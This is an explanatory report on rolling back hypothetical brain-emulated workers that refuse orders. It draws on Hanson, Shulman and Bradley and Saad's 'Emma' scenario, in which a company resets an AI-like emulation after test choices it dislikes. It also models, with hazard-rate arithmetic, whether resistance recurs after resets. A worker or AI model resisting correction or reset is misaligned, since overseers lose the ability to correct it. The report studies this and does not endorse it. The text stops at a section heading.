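# Rolling Back an Emulated Worker That Resists

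## What rollback is, and how it differs from other ways of resetting a mind

A brain emulation is a computer program that models a particular human brain in enough detail to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but economists and philosophers discuss the idea, partly because an emulation could do a job. The operator, meaning whoever controls the hardware and the saved copies (legal owner or not), could save an emulated worker's complete state, stop it, and later restart it from the saved copy, which no employer can do with a human. If the worker refused an order, protested, tried to organise its colleagues or quietly withheld effort, the operator could go back to a copy from before the trouble began. Database engineers call the equivalent operation a rollback, and this report uses the same word.

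*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it was missing. On this definition, an emulated worker's refusal would have the same causes as the person's own refusal would have had.

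Saving a living brain would mean measuring it down to its connections, and the methods that reach that resolution work on dead, sliced tissue. A running emulation is easier to save because every quantity in the model is already in the computer's memory, and copying memory is routine. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) calls emulations "ems" and describes loading one into blank hardware to make a new em with exactly the same memories and mental habits, whose experiences diverge from that point on. The copy has to include the emulation's connections, which change as it runs. Zanichelli and colleagues require, as a minimum for calling a model an emulation, that its connections grow and disappear, since that is part of how a brain learns. A program with fixed connections could work for months and retain almost nothing from it. A snapshot, a complete saved copy of an emulation's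 state at one moment, therefore holds what the emulation had learned by that moment and nothing later.

Real emulation had not come close to this by 2025 and 2026. According to the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had complete wiring diagrams for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, and a model of the fly's brain got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right. No laboratory had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. In humans, the largest volume mapped synapse by synapse was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, out of a brain of some 1.2 million, and human proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The start-up Eon Systems has since claimed the first full emulation of a fly brain in a simulated body, though The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*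 pointed out that the brain model came from a 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the part that connects it to the body. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, which finds that the main obstacle is now measurement rather than computing power. Computers can already simulate 86 billion neurons, about the human number, but none of these simulations is a copy of a particular person's brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human emulation "likely a few decades away".

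No emulated worker exists, so nobody has rolled one back. The distinctions below rest on arguments about emulations and a little arithmetic rather than experiments.

### A refusal on day 89

Suppose an emulated worker assesses insurance claims. After its general training, the operator takes a snapshot on day 0 and puts the worker to work. Over the following weeks the worker learns the firm's software and unwritten rules, gets faster, and makes friends with two colleagues. It also comes to believe that the firm rejects claims it ought to pay, and on day 89 it refuses to assess any more. The operator stops it and starts the day-0 snapshot in the same job. A run is the stretch of an emulation's life from when the operator starts a snapshot until the operator stops it or rolls it back, so the 89 days form one run and the restart begins another.

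Everything the worker learned or became during those 89 days is gone from its mind. It does not remember the claims or the arguments about them. Its skill with the firm's software is gone along with its grievance, because both were changes to one network and the operator replaced the whole network. It does not recognize the two friends, though they still know it. It also does not know that it refused or was restored, unless somebody tells it.

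Rollback removes the 89 days from the worker who carries on, but the operator can preserve the day-89 mind by storing a snapshot of it first. Hanson notes that archived copies could help an emulation society's courts establish what an em knew and intended. A stored day-89 snapshot could likewise help show what the worker knew and intended when it refused.

Rollback leaves much unchanged. The restored worker has the temperament, abilities and values it had on day 0, along with whatever the scanned person had learned over a lifetime before that. Any shift in its values during the run is undone. The job still has the same rules and the same kind of claims coming in. Rollback also preserves the worker's day-0 dispositions, which are standing tendencies to respond in a certain way to certain conditions, whether or not those conditions have arisen. The day-0 worker had never refused anything, but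 it may already have been disposed to refuse once it had seen enough wrongly rejected claims. If so, the snapshot contains that disposition too.

The operator could also return the worker to points after day 0. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes (minutes as the emulation experiences them). That makes 288 copies in a subjective day and more than 25,000 over the 89 days. An operator with such an archive could restore the worker to its state five minutes before the refusal and lose almost nothing, but the worker would still hold the same belief about the claims. Going back to day 0 erases both the belief and all the skill. Any snapshot in between would keep some of each, and none is a good compromise in this case because the worker acquired its competence and its objection from the same files.

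Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse-scale model needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. If the same rate held for the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, one snapshot would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, and the archive for the whole run would take 33 to 66 exabytes. Storing only the changes between copies would reduce the total, while a more detailed model would increase it. Hanson's estimate therefore depends heavily on cheap hardware in the economy he imagines. The day-89 case needs far less storage, because rolling a worker back takes only one snapshot.

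The days in the case are also subjective. Hanson expects a typical em to run at about a thousand times human speed, so a worker that refuses after 89 days of work would do so a little over two hours of clock time after it started.

### Resets for rest and resets against drift

On the hardware, restoring a whole snapshot stops one state and starts another, whatever the reason. Cases differ in who agreed to the restoration, what triggered it and how much was lost. In the day-89 case, only the operator agreed, the worker's refusal triggered the restoration, and the worker lost everything since the snapshot.

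Writers discussed other kinds of reset before they paid much attention to refusals. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He called these groups superorganisms. Much of their advantage comes from freely deleting and replacing their members.

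One use of this is to keep workers fresh. People work much worse when they are tired, distracted or bored, and not at all when asleep. An operator could save an emulation's state at regular intervals, find the most productive state, and start a copy of it whenever a short task came up. The operator would delete the copy when it finished, freeing the hardware for another. For a job that requires learning, the operator would let the emulation learn first, then save its state again and make copies from that. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

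Workers are refreshed when a task ends, whether or not they have done anything the operator dislikes. They lose only an hour or so of experience, and the operator plans the refresh so that useful knowledge is saved. In the day-89 case, the operator throws away useful knowledge to get rid of something else. Shulman says that members of a superorganism would accept deletion willingly, while self-concerned individuals "would prefer to escape". So refreshing counts as a harmless routine only among workers with the first outlook, and others might resist it if it were imposed on them.

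Shulman points out that some people might accept rollback because they take survival to consist in psychological continuity, whatever carries it. On this view, deleting an emulation and replacing it with a copy made the night before may be no worse than waking up with no memory of an evening of drinking. He also allows that some people who don't hold this view would accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier might accept death.

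Shulman also proposes using resets to keep emulations loyal. An operator could exhaustively test copies of a saved emulation, by staging situations and watching the software directly, until it understood their motives clearly. But minds change with experience, and copies sent to different places would change in different directions. Members of a superorganism could therefore consent to deletion after a limited time, before their values had moved far. Shulman imagines an army, a bureaucracy and a police force made up of copies from the same saved states, with a fresh copy replacing each member after a short period of work. He would also use resets to keep secrets. If inspectors from two rival countries regularly went back to saved states, neither side would need to fear that the inspectors' knowledge of its territory would later help an attacker.

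Among resets that are not responses to refusal, the scheduled reset is the most similar to the day-89 rollback. In both, the operator wants to prevent a mind from becoming unwilling to serve, and the mind loses everything since the snapshot. But a scheduled reset applies to every copy, changed or not, so the operator does not have to find out which ones have drifted. Rollback after a refusal applies only to a worker that has shown resistance, so a worker that has stopped believing in the job but hides it would keep its new convictions, which a scheduled reset would erase. The two also differ in consent, at least in Shulman's account of scheduled resets, where the copy accepts the time limit as a member of the group.

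### Copies that agreed to end

Hanson doubts that so much loyalty is necessary. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he replied that ordinary contracts would capture most of the gains. He argued that an em about to be copied can agree to terms on behalf of whoever results. Such a deal might set a copy's starting resources and end its life when it can no longer pay for itself. Hanson expects some selection for people and ems that accept these deals peacefully, but much less than it would take to produce devotion to a superorganism.

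Hanson's best-known example is the spur, a copy that an em makes at the start of the workday and that ends or retires by the close of it. Many spur tasks take about a subjective hour. Hanson thinks spurs would do most of the work in an em economy because they cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever the spur would have learned is lost. He thinks ems would see the end of a spur as "a part of them they choose not to remember" rather than as death.

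The phrase fits a spur because the em that decided to make the spur goes on living with its whole past intact, missing only the spur's few hours. After a rollback, no one has that kind of continuity, because the day-89 worker has stopped and the mind that carries on never made any decision about the matter. The cases also differ when retirement is an option. Hanson says that running a retired em slowly is very cheap, so an operator who promised a spur retirement instead of an ending could keep the promise at little cost. Offering the day-89 worker a slow retirement and starting the day-0 snapshot beside it would also solve the operator's staffing problem, but it would not be a rollback, because the refusing mind would still be running.

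The distinction is less clear when a spur changes its mind. Suppose a spur agrees at nine in the morning to end at five, and at five it asks to go on. The em that made it consented, and so did the spur, in the sense that it remembers consenting. An operator who ends it anyway is acting against resistance, much as on day 89. But ending the spur follows a term that both parties knew about, whereas the insurance worker never agreed to lose its last three months if it refused.

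An operator could try to close that gap by asking for agreement in advance. On day 0, before the snapshot, it might have the worker sign a clause allowing the operator to restore it if it refuses. A restore would then bring back the mind that signed, which would presumably be content with the clause. The day-89 worker, which objects, remembers signing but has since learned why it might not want to be held to the clause. Whether its earlier signature binds it is a moral question. Descriptively, the clause makes the rollback more like the end of a spur, but the two still differ because a spur ends at an hour fixed in advance, however it behaves.

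### Removing one memory and keeping the rest

An operator who could remove the worker's belief about the rejected claims without affecting its skill or friendships would have little use for rollback. The operator might do this after a refusal, or merely because the worker had an unwanted thought. The worker might or might not consent, and might even ask to have a painful memory removed. It would lose the chosen memory and anything that depended on it, and nobody can say how much that would be.

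Rollback requires no understanding of the mind, because the operator restores the whole file, whereas deleting one belief requires knowing where in the network it lies and what else depends on the same connections. Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when emulation arrives, so nobody will be able to reorganise ems usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks. Current science supports him, at least for early emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues list inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem, and no one yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. That might change, because the operators Shulman describes could run experiments on thousands or millions of copies and delete the failures, which is a quicker way to learn about brains than any neuroscientists now have. Until operators had learned enough to delete a single belief, their nearest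 substitute would be to restore a snapshot taken after the training and before the grievance, if one existed.

### Sorting Emma's resets

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) combine most of these operations in a thought experiment, which they use to argue that making such a mind safe could easily wrong it. In 2080, a fictional company called OpenMind is building an emulation named Emma. It combines scans of thousands of volunteers rather than copying one person, and Emma thinks coherently only after millions of subjective years of trial and error. The company then tests her in virtual settings that pit her values against humanity's interests, often letting her believe that she has escaped into the real world. A later stage of refinement lasts about ten million subjective years, or just under two years of clock time. OpenMind then gives her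 a limited release, tests large numbers of interacting copies, and begins mass sales.

OpenMind resets Emma for several reasons, which the scenario does not always keep apart.

| What OpenMind does | What sets it off | Nearest kind of reset |
|---|---|---|
| Erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again | An undesirable choice in a test | Rollback after resistance, with a change of disposition added |
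| Erases her memory at regular intervals | The passage of time, even when she behaves as intended | Shulman's reset against drift |
| Rolls her back to earlier, more productive states | The need for sleep, or mental decline | Shulman's reset for rest |
| Lets her hand parts of a problem to short-lived copies | A problem that divides into parts | Hanson's spurs |
| Deletes her belief that humans would be wrong to dominate AI systems | The appearance of the belief | Deletion of a chosen memory |

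Emma has a part in the decision only in the row about short-lived copies, because she divides up the problem. The scenario does not specify whether the copies know that they will end. In the other rows, OpenMind acts without asking her. Shulman's superorganisms and Hanson's ems arrange their resets among willing parties, whereas Bradley and Saad give the same techniques to a company whose worker has no say.

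Rollbacks for productivity look the most innocent. Emma's psychology ages although her hardware does not, and after more than a hundred subjective years without a reset her performance falls drastically. OpenMind also finds that for many bureaucratic tasks she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. But restoring a snapshot also erases whatever she has come to think since it was taken, whether or not anyone meant to remove it. If Emma were both tired and resentful, one restore would remove both the fatigue and the resentment, and the operator could log it as rest. Nothing in the restored Emma would show the real reason. To tell a rollback for productivity from one against resistance, an outsider would have to look at the operator's records or compare the timing of the resets with that of her complaints.

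OpenMind's regular erasures are meant to keep Emma from having the opportunity to form subversive plans, whereas Shulman wanted to stop values from drifting. OpenMind's worry would apply even if Emma's values had not changed at all. The mechanism, the loss and the trigger, a time limit, are the same. But Emma has not consented to the limit, so OpenMind is imposing it on her.

OpenMind's treatment of Emma after she makes an undesirable choice bears most directly on the day-89 worker, but it is the hardest entry to classify. Bradley and Saad write that her memory is erased without saying how. If OpenMind restores an earlier snapshot, this is rollback. If it removes the episode and keeps the rest, it is deletion of a chosen memory. Either way, OpenMind also adjusts her parameters, which changes how she tends to respond, whereas a plain rollback leaves those tendencies as they were in the snapshot.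 The insurance worker's operator restores the day-0 mind unchanged and gives it the same claims, so it has none of OpenMind's reasons for expecting a different choice the next time.

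## Why a restored worker may refuse again

The operator in the insurance case arguably should not expect a different result from the second run. The argument for this starts from three premises.

1. Resistance comes from a worker's dispositions, its memories and its situation acting together.
2. Rollback returns the dispositions and memories to their state at the snapshot.
3. Rollback does not change the situation.

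If all three hold, the restored worker is as likely to resist over the same span of work as it was the first time. This recurrence argument gives only a probability, so it does not predict that the worker will refuse again on day 89. It also applies only to runs of the same length, so it does not show what the operator would gain by restoring the worker every week, before problems had time to develop.

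The case that a restored worker may refuse again rests on reasoning about emulations, with some support from engineers who restart crashing programs and from doctors whose patients lost their memories. The engineering evidence is much better than the medical evidence.

In the insurance case, the worker refused because of its disposition (it was unwilling to help cheat people), its memories of the files it had read, and its situation at a firm that kept rejecting claims it ought to pay. Without that disposition, the worker could have read the same files and carried on, and at a firm that paid its claims it would have found no reason to stop. Rollback removes only the memories, and the worker forms them again as it reads files on the job.

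Shulman's argument about loyal copies depends on the second premise too. A snapshot that preserves loyalty will also preserve an unwillingness to cheat claimants. If the operator has started fifty copies of the day-0 worker in fifty branch offices, one refusal is evidence that the others may refuse as well.

### Where the refusal came from

The recurrence argument is weakest where it treats the refusal as the product of lasting causes, because an accident could also have caused it. For example, somebody might misfile a letter from a claimant's widow on day 60, so that it lands in the worker's queue. Without the letter, the worker would have gone on taking the rejections for honest mistakes. If such letters go astray in one run out of fifty, the restored worker has a one-in-fifty chance of seeing one. The recurrence argument still holds in this case, because the chance was also one in fifty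 the first time. The operator was unlucky, and the restored worker will very probably keep working.

The worker might also have developed its objection on the job. Perhaps on day 0 it followed instructions and left questions of fairness to others, and then one of its two friends spent weeks persuading it that instructions are no excuse. Rollback removes this new disposition along with the memory of the conversations. Whether the disposition returns depends on what produced it. If it came from the friend, and the friend has since left the firm, the restored worker may stay as it was on day 0. If it came from reading the files, the restored worker will probably develop it again, because it is still a careful person, and a careful person who reads enough of them tends to start asking questions.

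A critic could fairly object that this last step makes the argument too easy to defend, since whatever a mind does, one can say afterwards that it was disposed to do it. To be definite, the argument must specify what share of the ways those 89 days could have gone would have ended in refusal. Rollback helps the operator very little if most would have, but it solves most of the problem if refusal depended on one particular friend and one stray letter. Early operators probably could not determine that share by inspecting the snapshot, but they could estimate it by rerunning the snapshot.

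Temperament is the worst cause of refusal for the operator, because rollback cannot remove it. If the scanned person had twice resigned from jobs on principle before the scan, restoring day 0 would not help, and even the oldest snapshot, the scan itself, would be too late. The operator would have to change the job or hire an emulation of somebody else. Selecting for people who accept an agreed ending, as Hanson expects, would not help either, because a person can accept ending at five o'clock and still refuse to cheat a widow.

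These cases look identical to the operator on day 89, when the worker stops doing its job. They differ in how often the worker would stop if the operator ran the 89 days many times.

### The same chance and the same outcome

An emulation is a program, so an operator could in principle repeat a run exactly. The operator would have to restore the snapshot and feed in every claim, message and remark from the 89 days at the same moments as before, along with any random numbers the emulation uses. The worker would then refuse on day 89 in the same words. An insurance office would not normally repeat a run this way. New claims arrive and colleagues have moved on to other subjects, so the restored worker meets the same kind of situation with different details. The chance of refusal may be the same, but the worker could either refuse or comply this time.

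Computer engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Jim Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, studied failures at Tandem Computers, which made machines designed to keep running when a part failed. He divided software faults into two kinds. A Bohrbug, which he likened to Niels Bohr's solid atom, makes the program fail every time it retries the same operation. A Heisenbug, named after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, tends to vanish on a retry because conditions have changed slightly. It typically depends on a rare coincidence, such as two processes accessing the same data at the same moment or a counter overflowing.

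Gray conjectured that most faults in software in use are Heisenbugs. To test this, he read the error logs of one program, the spooler, on several dozen systems. When a spooler process hit a fault, it stopped, and a twin took over and tried the same operation. If the twin failed too, he counted the fault as a Bohrbug. He found one Bohrbug among 132 faults. This was his only experiment of the kind, and he presented the general claim as a conjecture.

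Gray's explanation of the ratio suggests that an operator should not expect 131 out of 132 refusals to vanish on restart. He argued that by the time a program has gone through design reviews, testing and months of use, engineers have removed nearly all the faults that strike every time, so the ones left are triggered by rare coincidences. New products can still have faults that recur. About a third of the 166 system failures that customers reported to Tandem over seven months came from a new product with a recurring problem.

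An emulated worker in its first job at a firm is a new product in this sense, and nobody has yet weeded out its reliable refusals. Shulman's exhaustive testing of saved emulations would remove some of them, but only in situations the testers thought to stage. A firm that believed its rejections were fair would be unlikely to test how its assessors react to unfair ones.

A refusal also differs from a crash in having reasons. The worker came to its view of the firm by reading files, and it could have read them in almost any order and reached the same view, provided the firm was in fact rejecting good claims. A refusal like that is closer to a Bohrbug, and one that depended on the widow's letter is closer to a Heisenbug. (Calling a refusal a fault takes the operator's point of view, of course. The worker may be right about the claims.)

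The engineering record also shows that a retry helps the operator only to the extent that something is different the second time. One design Gray reviews runs the same instructions in step on two processors, so that one can carry on if the other breaks. This protects well against broken hardware but not at all against Heisenbugs, because both processors meet the same coincidence at the same moment and fail together.

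### Restarting under changed conditions

The operator can deliberately make the restored run differ from the first. The University of Washington's *undo & selective replay*, a set of course notes on building computer systems, lists the options when a failure recurs on every retry: change the environment, change or drop the input, or change the code. For the insurance worker, changing the environment might mean assigning a new manager or letting assessors flag rejections they think are wrong. Changing the input would mean sending the doubtful claims to somebody else. Changing the code would mean editing the worker's mind, which early operators would probably not know how to do with any precision. Any of these changes makes the third premise false, so the recurrence argument no longer applies.

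Qin, Tucek and colleagues (2005), in *Rx*, tested how much such changes add to a plain rollback. Their system saves a running program's state several times a second. When the program fails, the system rolls it back to a recent checkpoint and changes its environment, but not its code, before letting it try again. The system can leave spare room at the edges of each block of memory so that overflowing data does no harm, fill new memory with zeros, or change the timing of events. As a last resort, it can drop the user request that triggered the failure.

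The researchers tested Rx on four server programs with six bugs, four genuine and two planted, running each experiment twenty times. Rx got the programs past all six bugs. Rollback without changes and a complete restart both failed every time on the five bugs that recur with the same input. On the sixth, a timing fault in the MySQL database, both worked 40 per cent of the time.

That 40 per cent complicates Gray's division. A timing fault should be a Heisenbug, yet it came back in 60 per cent of the retries because the ordering of events that triggered it kept recurring. Faults recur at rates anywhere from almost never to always, and there is no reason to expect refusals to divide more neatly into two kinds.

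Rx also has limits that carry over to the worker:

- Once a program is safely past the trouble, Rx withdraws its changes. The insurance worker never gets past the trouble, because doubtful claims keep arriving, so the operator would have to maintain its change for as long as the worker held the job.
- Rx cannot cure faults that build up over hours or days, such as a program that slowly uses up the computer's memory. A recent checkpoint already contains most of the damage, so Qin and colleagues resort to a complete restart. A grievance that grows file by file is similar, except that even a worker restored from day 0 begins accumulating the same evidence the next morning.
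- Rx can do nothing about failures that it does not detect. The operator is in the same position with a worker that withholds effort quietly.

Rx also helps diagnose failures, which an operator might value more than the recovery itself. The change that stops a failure points to its cause. If adding spare room around memory blocks stops a crash, for instance, data was probably spilling over. An operator could investigate a refusal in the same way, restarting the day-0 worker once with the doubtful claims diverted, once with a different manager and once with shorter hours. If only diverting the claims prevents the refusal, the operator has learned what the worker objected to. Asking the worker on day 89 would have been easier, though a worker may not give its real reason to the party it is in dispute with.

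When the operator is changing the situation anyway, rollback helps most if the operator means to hide the cause of the refusal and least if it means to remove it. Suppose the firm starts paying the claims it ought to pay. The day-89 worker stopped because the firm was not paying them, so it might well go back to work, with three months of skill and two friendships intact. Restoring the day-0 worker would help only if the day-89 worker had lost all trust in the firm. Now suppose the firm keeps rejecting the claims and routes them to another desk. The day-89 worker knows about them and would probably still object, whereas the day-0 worker might never find out.

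An operator that rolled a worker back and changed its job in the same week could easily credit the wrong change. Psychiatrists made a similar mistake with insulin. From the 1930s they used it to put patients with schizophrenia into repeated comas, and many improved. According to Cleghorn (1990), in *The McGill Experience of Robert A. Cleghorn, MD*, controlled studies came only decades later and indicated that much of the benefit had come from moving patients off the back wards into better surroundings, where staff paid them more attention.

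### People who lose their memories

The closest human parallel to a series of short rollbacks is probably transient global amnesia, in which an otherwise healthy adult suddenly stops forming new memories for some hours. Patients typically ask where they are or what has happened, forget the answer, and ask again, often in much the same words. We would expect this from the recurrence argument, since the person, the puzzling situation and the missing knowledge are the same each time. But this is a clinical observation about a question that almost anyone would ask in an unexplained hospital room. It is weak evidence about whether someone would make the same difficult decision twice after three months of thought.

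Lasting amnesia allows a longer trial, but it is weak evidence of whether a restored worker would refuse again. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* describes a young man after an operation on both sides of his brain had damaged most of the hippocampal complex, which is needed for forming new memories. He could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom, and he seemed to recall nothing of his days there. He had also lost some older memories, including the death of a favourite uncle three years earlier, which is a little like being rolled back to an earlier date. But his is a single case, and his forgetting does not show whether he would make the same choices again. He also had a brain injury, which a restored emulation would not have. Amnesia is also less thorough than rollback, because people with this kind of damage can still get better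 at manual skills through practice.

*A Ten-Year Follow-Up Study of Electrocoma Therapy* traced 65 electroshock patients whose main problem was depression. The immediate results were generally excellent, but 32 patients later had recurrences that needed further courses, and the study concluded that the treatment neither hastened nor delayed them. In other words, the treatment ended an episode without changing the tendency to have more. The comparison with refusal is loose, since depression comes and goes from causes of its own and the treatment did not work by returning anyone to an earlier state.

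Ewen Cameron, who headed psychiatry at McGill University in Montreal from 1943 to 1964, came closer to attempting a reset. He called his method depatterning and meant it to clear away schizophrenic behaviour so that the patient could rebuild a healthier life. Robert Cleghorn, who worked under Cameron and succeeded him, describes the procedure as Cameron published it in 1962. Staff kept the patient asleep with barbiturates and the antipsychotic chlorpromazine, and after three days began giving electroshocks twice a day. After 30 to 60 shocks the patient no longer knew the time, the place or whether they were married, and might be incontinent. The symptoms of schizophrenia had also gone. Time magazine described a patient at this stage as one who "recognizes nobody and does not care". Staff kept the patient in this state for a week and then tapered off the shocks.

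Cameron claimed that the amnesia was selective, so that memories of ordinary life returned while memories of the illness mostly did not. Of 30 patients, he counted one complete recovery, nine social recoveries and nineteen who improved, with one still in hospital. He reported a readmission rate of 10 per cent, against 31 per cent for untreated patients. Other doctors who used intensive electroshock had less success. Another team reported in 1957 that 93 of its 100 patients went home, but 22 of those relapsed within eight months.

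After the treatment had cleared their memories, Cameron's patients had a shock every month and moderate doses of chlorpromazine for two years, and when psychotic symptoms reappeared the staff sometimes repeated the whole course. His figures therefore do not distinguish the effect of the reset from the effect of the drug. After Cameron left, Cleghorn appointed a group to judge the method. A. E. Schwartzman presented its findings in October 1965 and later published the follow-up with P. E. Termansen. By Cleghorn's account, the group concluded that depatterning had no advantage over chlorpromazine or similar drugs alone. But Cleghorn was not neutral. He had doubted the method for years, had chaired a committee that cut the number of patients receiving it, and soon restricted it himself.

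Even at face value, the finding gives the recurrence argument only modest support. It fits the idea that erasing a person's recent memories does little lasting good unless something else changes, in this case the medication. But a refusal is a decision rather than an illness like schizophrenia, and electroshock disrupts a brain without restoring it to an earlier condition. The memory losses were also far from precise, and former patients were still suing over them in the 1980s, whereas rollback would remove exactly what came after the snapshot. Neither Cameron's failure to make resets work nor his early figures suggesting success should reassure an operator.

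### What a refusal tells the operator

The operator has to compare the worker's second run with what it expected before the first run, whereas the recurrence argument compares the second run with the first. Rollback does not change the worker's real chance of refusing in that job, but a refusal is evidence that this chance was higher than the operator had thought.

Suppose the operator begins by expecting a 10 per cent chance of refusal per run. The figure is only for illustration. It is unsure of the true chance for this snapshot in this job, and a standard way to represent that uncertainty is a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over every possible chance from 0 to 1. The version called Beta(1,9) has an average of 1/(1+9), or 10 per cent. Updating it takes only addition: each refusal adds one to the first number, and each run completed without a refusal adds one to the second. After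 *r* refusals in *n* runs the expected chance is

(1 + *r*) / (10 + *n*).

After one refusal in one run, the estimated chance of refusal in the next run is 2/11, or 18 per cent. After five refusals in five runs, it is 6/15, or 40 per cent. After one refusal followed by nine runs without a refusal, it is 2/20, which returns the estimate to 10 per cent.

The estimate is only 40 per cent for a worker that has refused every time because the Beta(1,9) prior assigns a 1 in 512 chance to a worker refusing more often than not. Other priors with the same 10 per cent average can give very different estimates.

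| What the operator believes at the start | Before any run | After one refusal in one run | After five in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every snapshot refuses in exactly 10 per cent of runs | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Beta(1,9): the chance varies, and is usually small | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9): most snapshots almost never refuse, a few almost always do | 10% | 55% | 85% |
| One snapshot in ten always refuses, and the rest never do | 10% | 100% | 100% |

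In the top row, the pure Heisenbug, a refusal is bad luck and the operator learns nothing from it. In the bottom row, the pure Bohrbug, one refusal means the worker will refuse that job every time, so another rollback to the same job is a waste of time. Nobody knows which row is nearest the truth, because that depends on where refusals tend to come from and there are no emulated workers to study. Five refusals in a row would be a strong hint, since the probability of that record is about 1 in 2,000 under Beta(1,9) and about 1 in 41 under Beta(0.1, 0.9). An operator that saw it should doubt its original assumption before trusting the 40 per cent figure.

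All of this assumes the runs are independent trials. If the operator replayed the same inputs exactly, five refusals would provide no more evidence than one.

By the same arithmetic, it is hard to tell whether a change in conditions has worked. Suppose that after one refusal the operator diverts the doubtful claims, restores the day-0 worker, and gets a quiet run. An operator who started from Beta(1,9) should have expected a quiet run 82 per cent of the time even if the change did nothing. The operator would need 33 quiet runs in a row, or about eight years of the worker's subjective time, before the probability of getting them with an ineffective change fell below 5 per cent. At the speed Hanson expects, the operator could run 33 copies side by side and finish in a little over two hours, provided that each copy read different claims.

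## When resetting postpones resistance and when it hastens it

The chance that a worker refuses during a run doesn't show when in the run it is likely to refuse. That timing matters a great deal to an operator that restores its workers on a schedule, whether or not they have refused. A worker restored to day 0 every ten days relives the same ten days and never reaches the eleventh. This postpones refusal if those are the calmest days of the job and hastens it if they are the worst.

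The hazard rate is the chance per day that a worker who has not yet resisted starts to do so. Engineers use hazard rates to describe how machines fail. *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart* (Eliazar and Reuveni, 2020) gives cars, planes and adult human bodies as examples of things whose hazard rate rises with age. The rate falls for technologies such as the wheel and the English alphabet, because the longer people have used them, the more likely they are to keep using them. Nobody has measured a hazard rate for an emulated worker's refusals. The results below apply mathematics to invented numbers, so they show what follows from a given pattern of resistance, not which pattern a real worker would have.

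### The reset formula

Let T be the day on which a worker would first resist if the operator never reset it. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T is later than day t. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Suppose the operator restores the day-0 snapshot every τ days until the worker resists, and that restoring costs nothing. M(τ) is the average number of working days until the first resistance, counted across all restorations.

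Each stretch of work lasts τ days, or less if the worker resists before then. Its average length is the area under S between day 0 and day τ, because each day adds to the average in proportion to the chance that the worker is still working on it. With probability S(τ) the worker gets through the stretch, goes back to day 0, and has M(τ) days ahead of it again on average. So

M(τ) = [area under S from 0 to τ] + S(τ) × M(τ),

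and solving for M(τ) gives

M(τ) = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt / (1 − S(τ)).

*Mean-performance of sharp restart I* (Eliazar and Reuveni, 2020) derives the same formula for any task with a random completion time. The formula holds only if the worker meets the same kind of situation after every reset, with fresh details each time. More simply, a fixed schedule repeats the first τ days of the hazard curve for ever and removes everything after day τ.

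### Three workers who last 89 days on average

Imagine three emulated workers, each of whom would first resist after 88.6 days on average if left alone, which is about when the insurance worker refused. Their survival functions all belong to the Weibull family, a standard choice in reliability engineering:

S(t) = exp(−(t / scale)^shape).

The hazard rate rises over time if the shape parameter is above 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1, and falls if it is below 1.

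The worker with the rising hazard (shape 2, scale 100) is accumulating a grievance. The insurance worker is probably of this kind, since every wrongly rejected claim it read added to the case against the firm. With these parameters, the hazard rate is 0.2 per cent a day on day 10 and 1.8 per cent on day 89. In any ten-day run that starts from day 0, the worker has only a 1 per cent chance of resisting.

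When random events provoke resistance, the hazard is constant, here 1.1 per cent per day. The worker would otherwise tolerate the job indefinitely, but on any day a manager might insult it or it might receive a widow's letter. Its chance of refusing the next day is the same after 80 days as after one.

A falling hazard (shape 0.5, scale 44.3) fits an initial shock followed by adjustment. The worker wakes to find that it is a copy, that it lives in a computer and that its old life belongs to somebody else. It has a 14 per cent chance of refusing on the first day. If it keeps working, it gets used to its situation, and by day 89 its chance of refusing has dropped to 0.8 per cent a day.

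The table gives the average number of days to first resistance for each worker under different schedules.

| Operator restores day 0 | Rising hazard | Constant hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Every 90 days | 127 | 89 | 49 |
| Every 30 days | 338 | 89 | 32 |
| Every 10 days | 1,002 | 89 | 19 |
| Every day | 10,000 | 89 | 6.5 |

With ten-day resets, the aggrieved worker takes more than eleven times as long to resist, because its grievance has little time to build. The resets have no effect on when the randomly provoked worker resists. The shocked worker resists in less than a quarter of the time, because it makes the same discovery after every reset and never has time to adjust. Over a 90-day contract, ten-day resets raise the aggrieved worker's chance of finishing without resistance from 44 to 91 per cent and lower the shocked worker's from 24 to 1.4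 per cent.

An operator that pools records from different workers could easily conclude, wrongly, that resets hasten refusal. Suppose half of its workers have a constant hazard with an average of 20 days to refusal, and the other half a constant hazard with an average of 157. The overall average is again about 89 days. The hazard rate in the pooled records falls over time because the workers with the higher hazard tend to refuse early, leaving mostly those with the lower one. If the operator applied the formula to the pooled curve, it would expect ten-day resets to cut the average to 39 days. The resets would actually leave the average unchanged, because each worker's hazard is constant. The formula applies to repeated runs from one snapshot, so the operator has to estimate the curve from one snapshot too.

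### Spare parts, buses and random restarts

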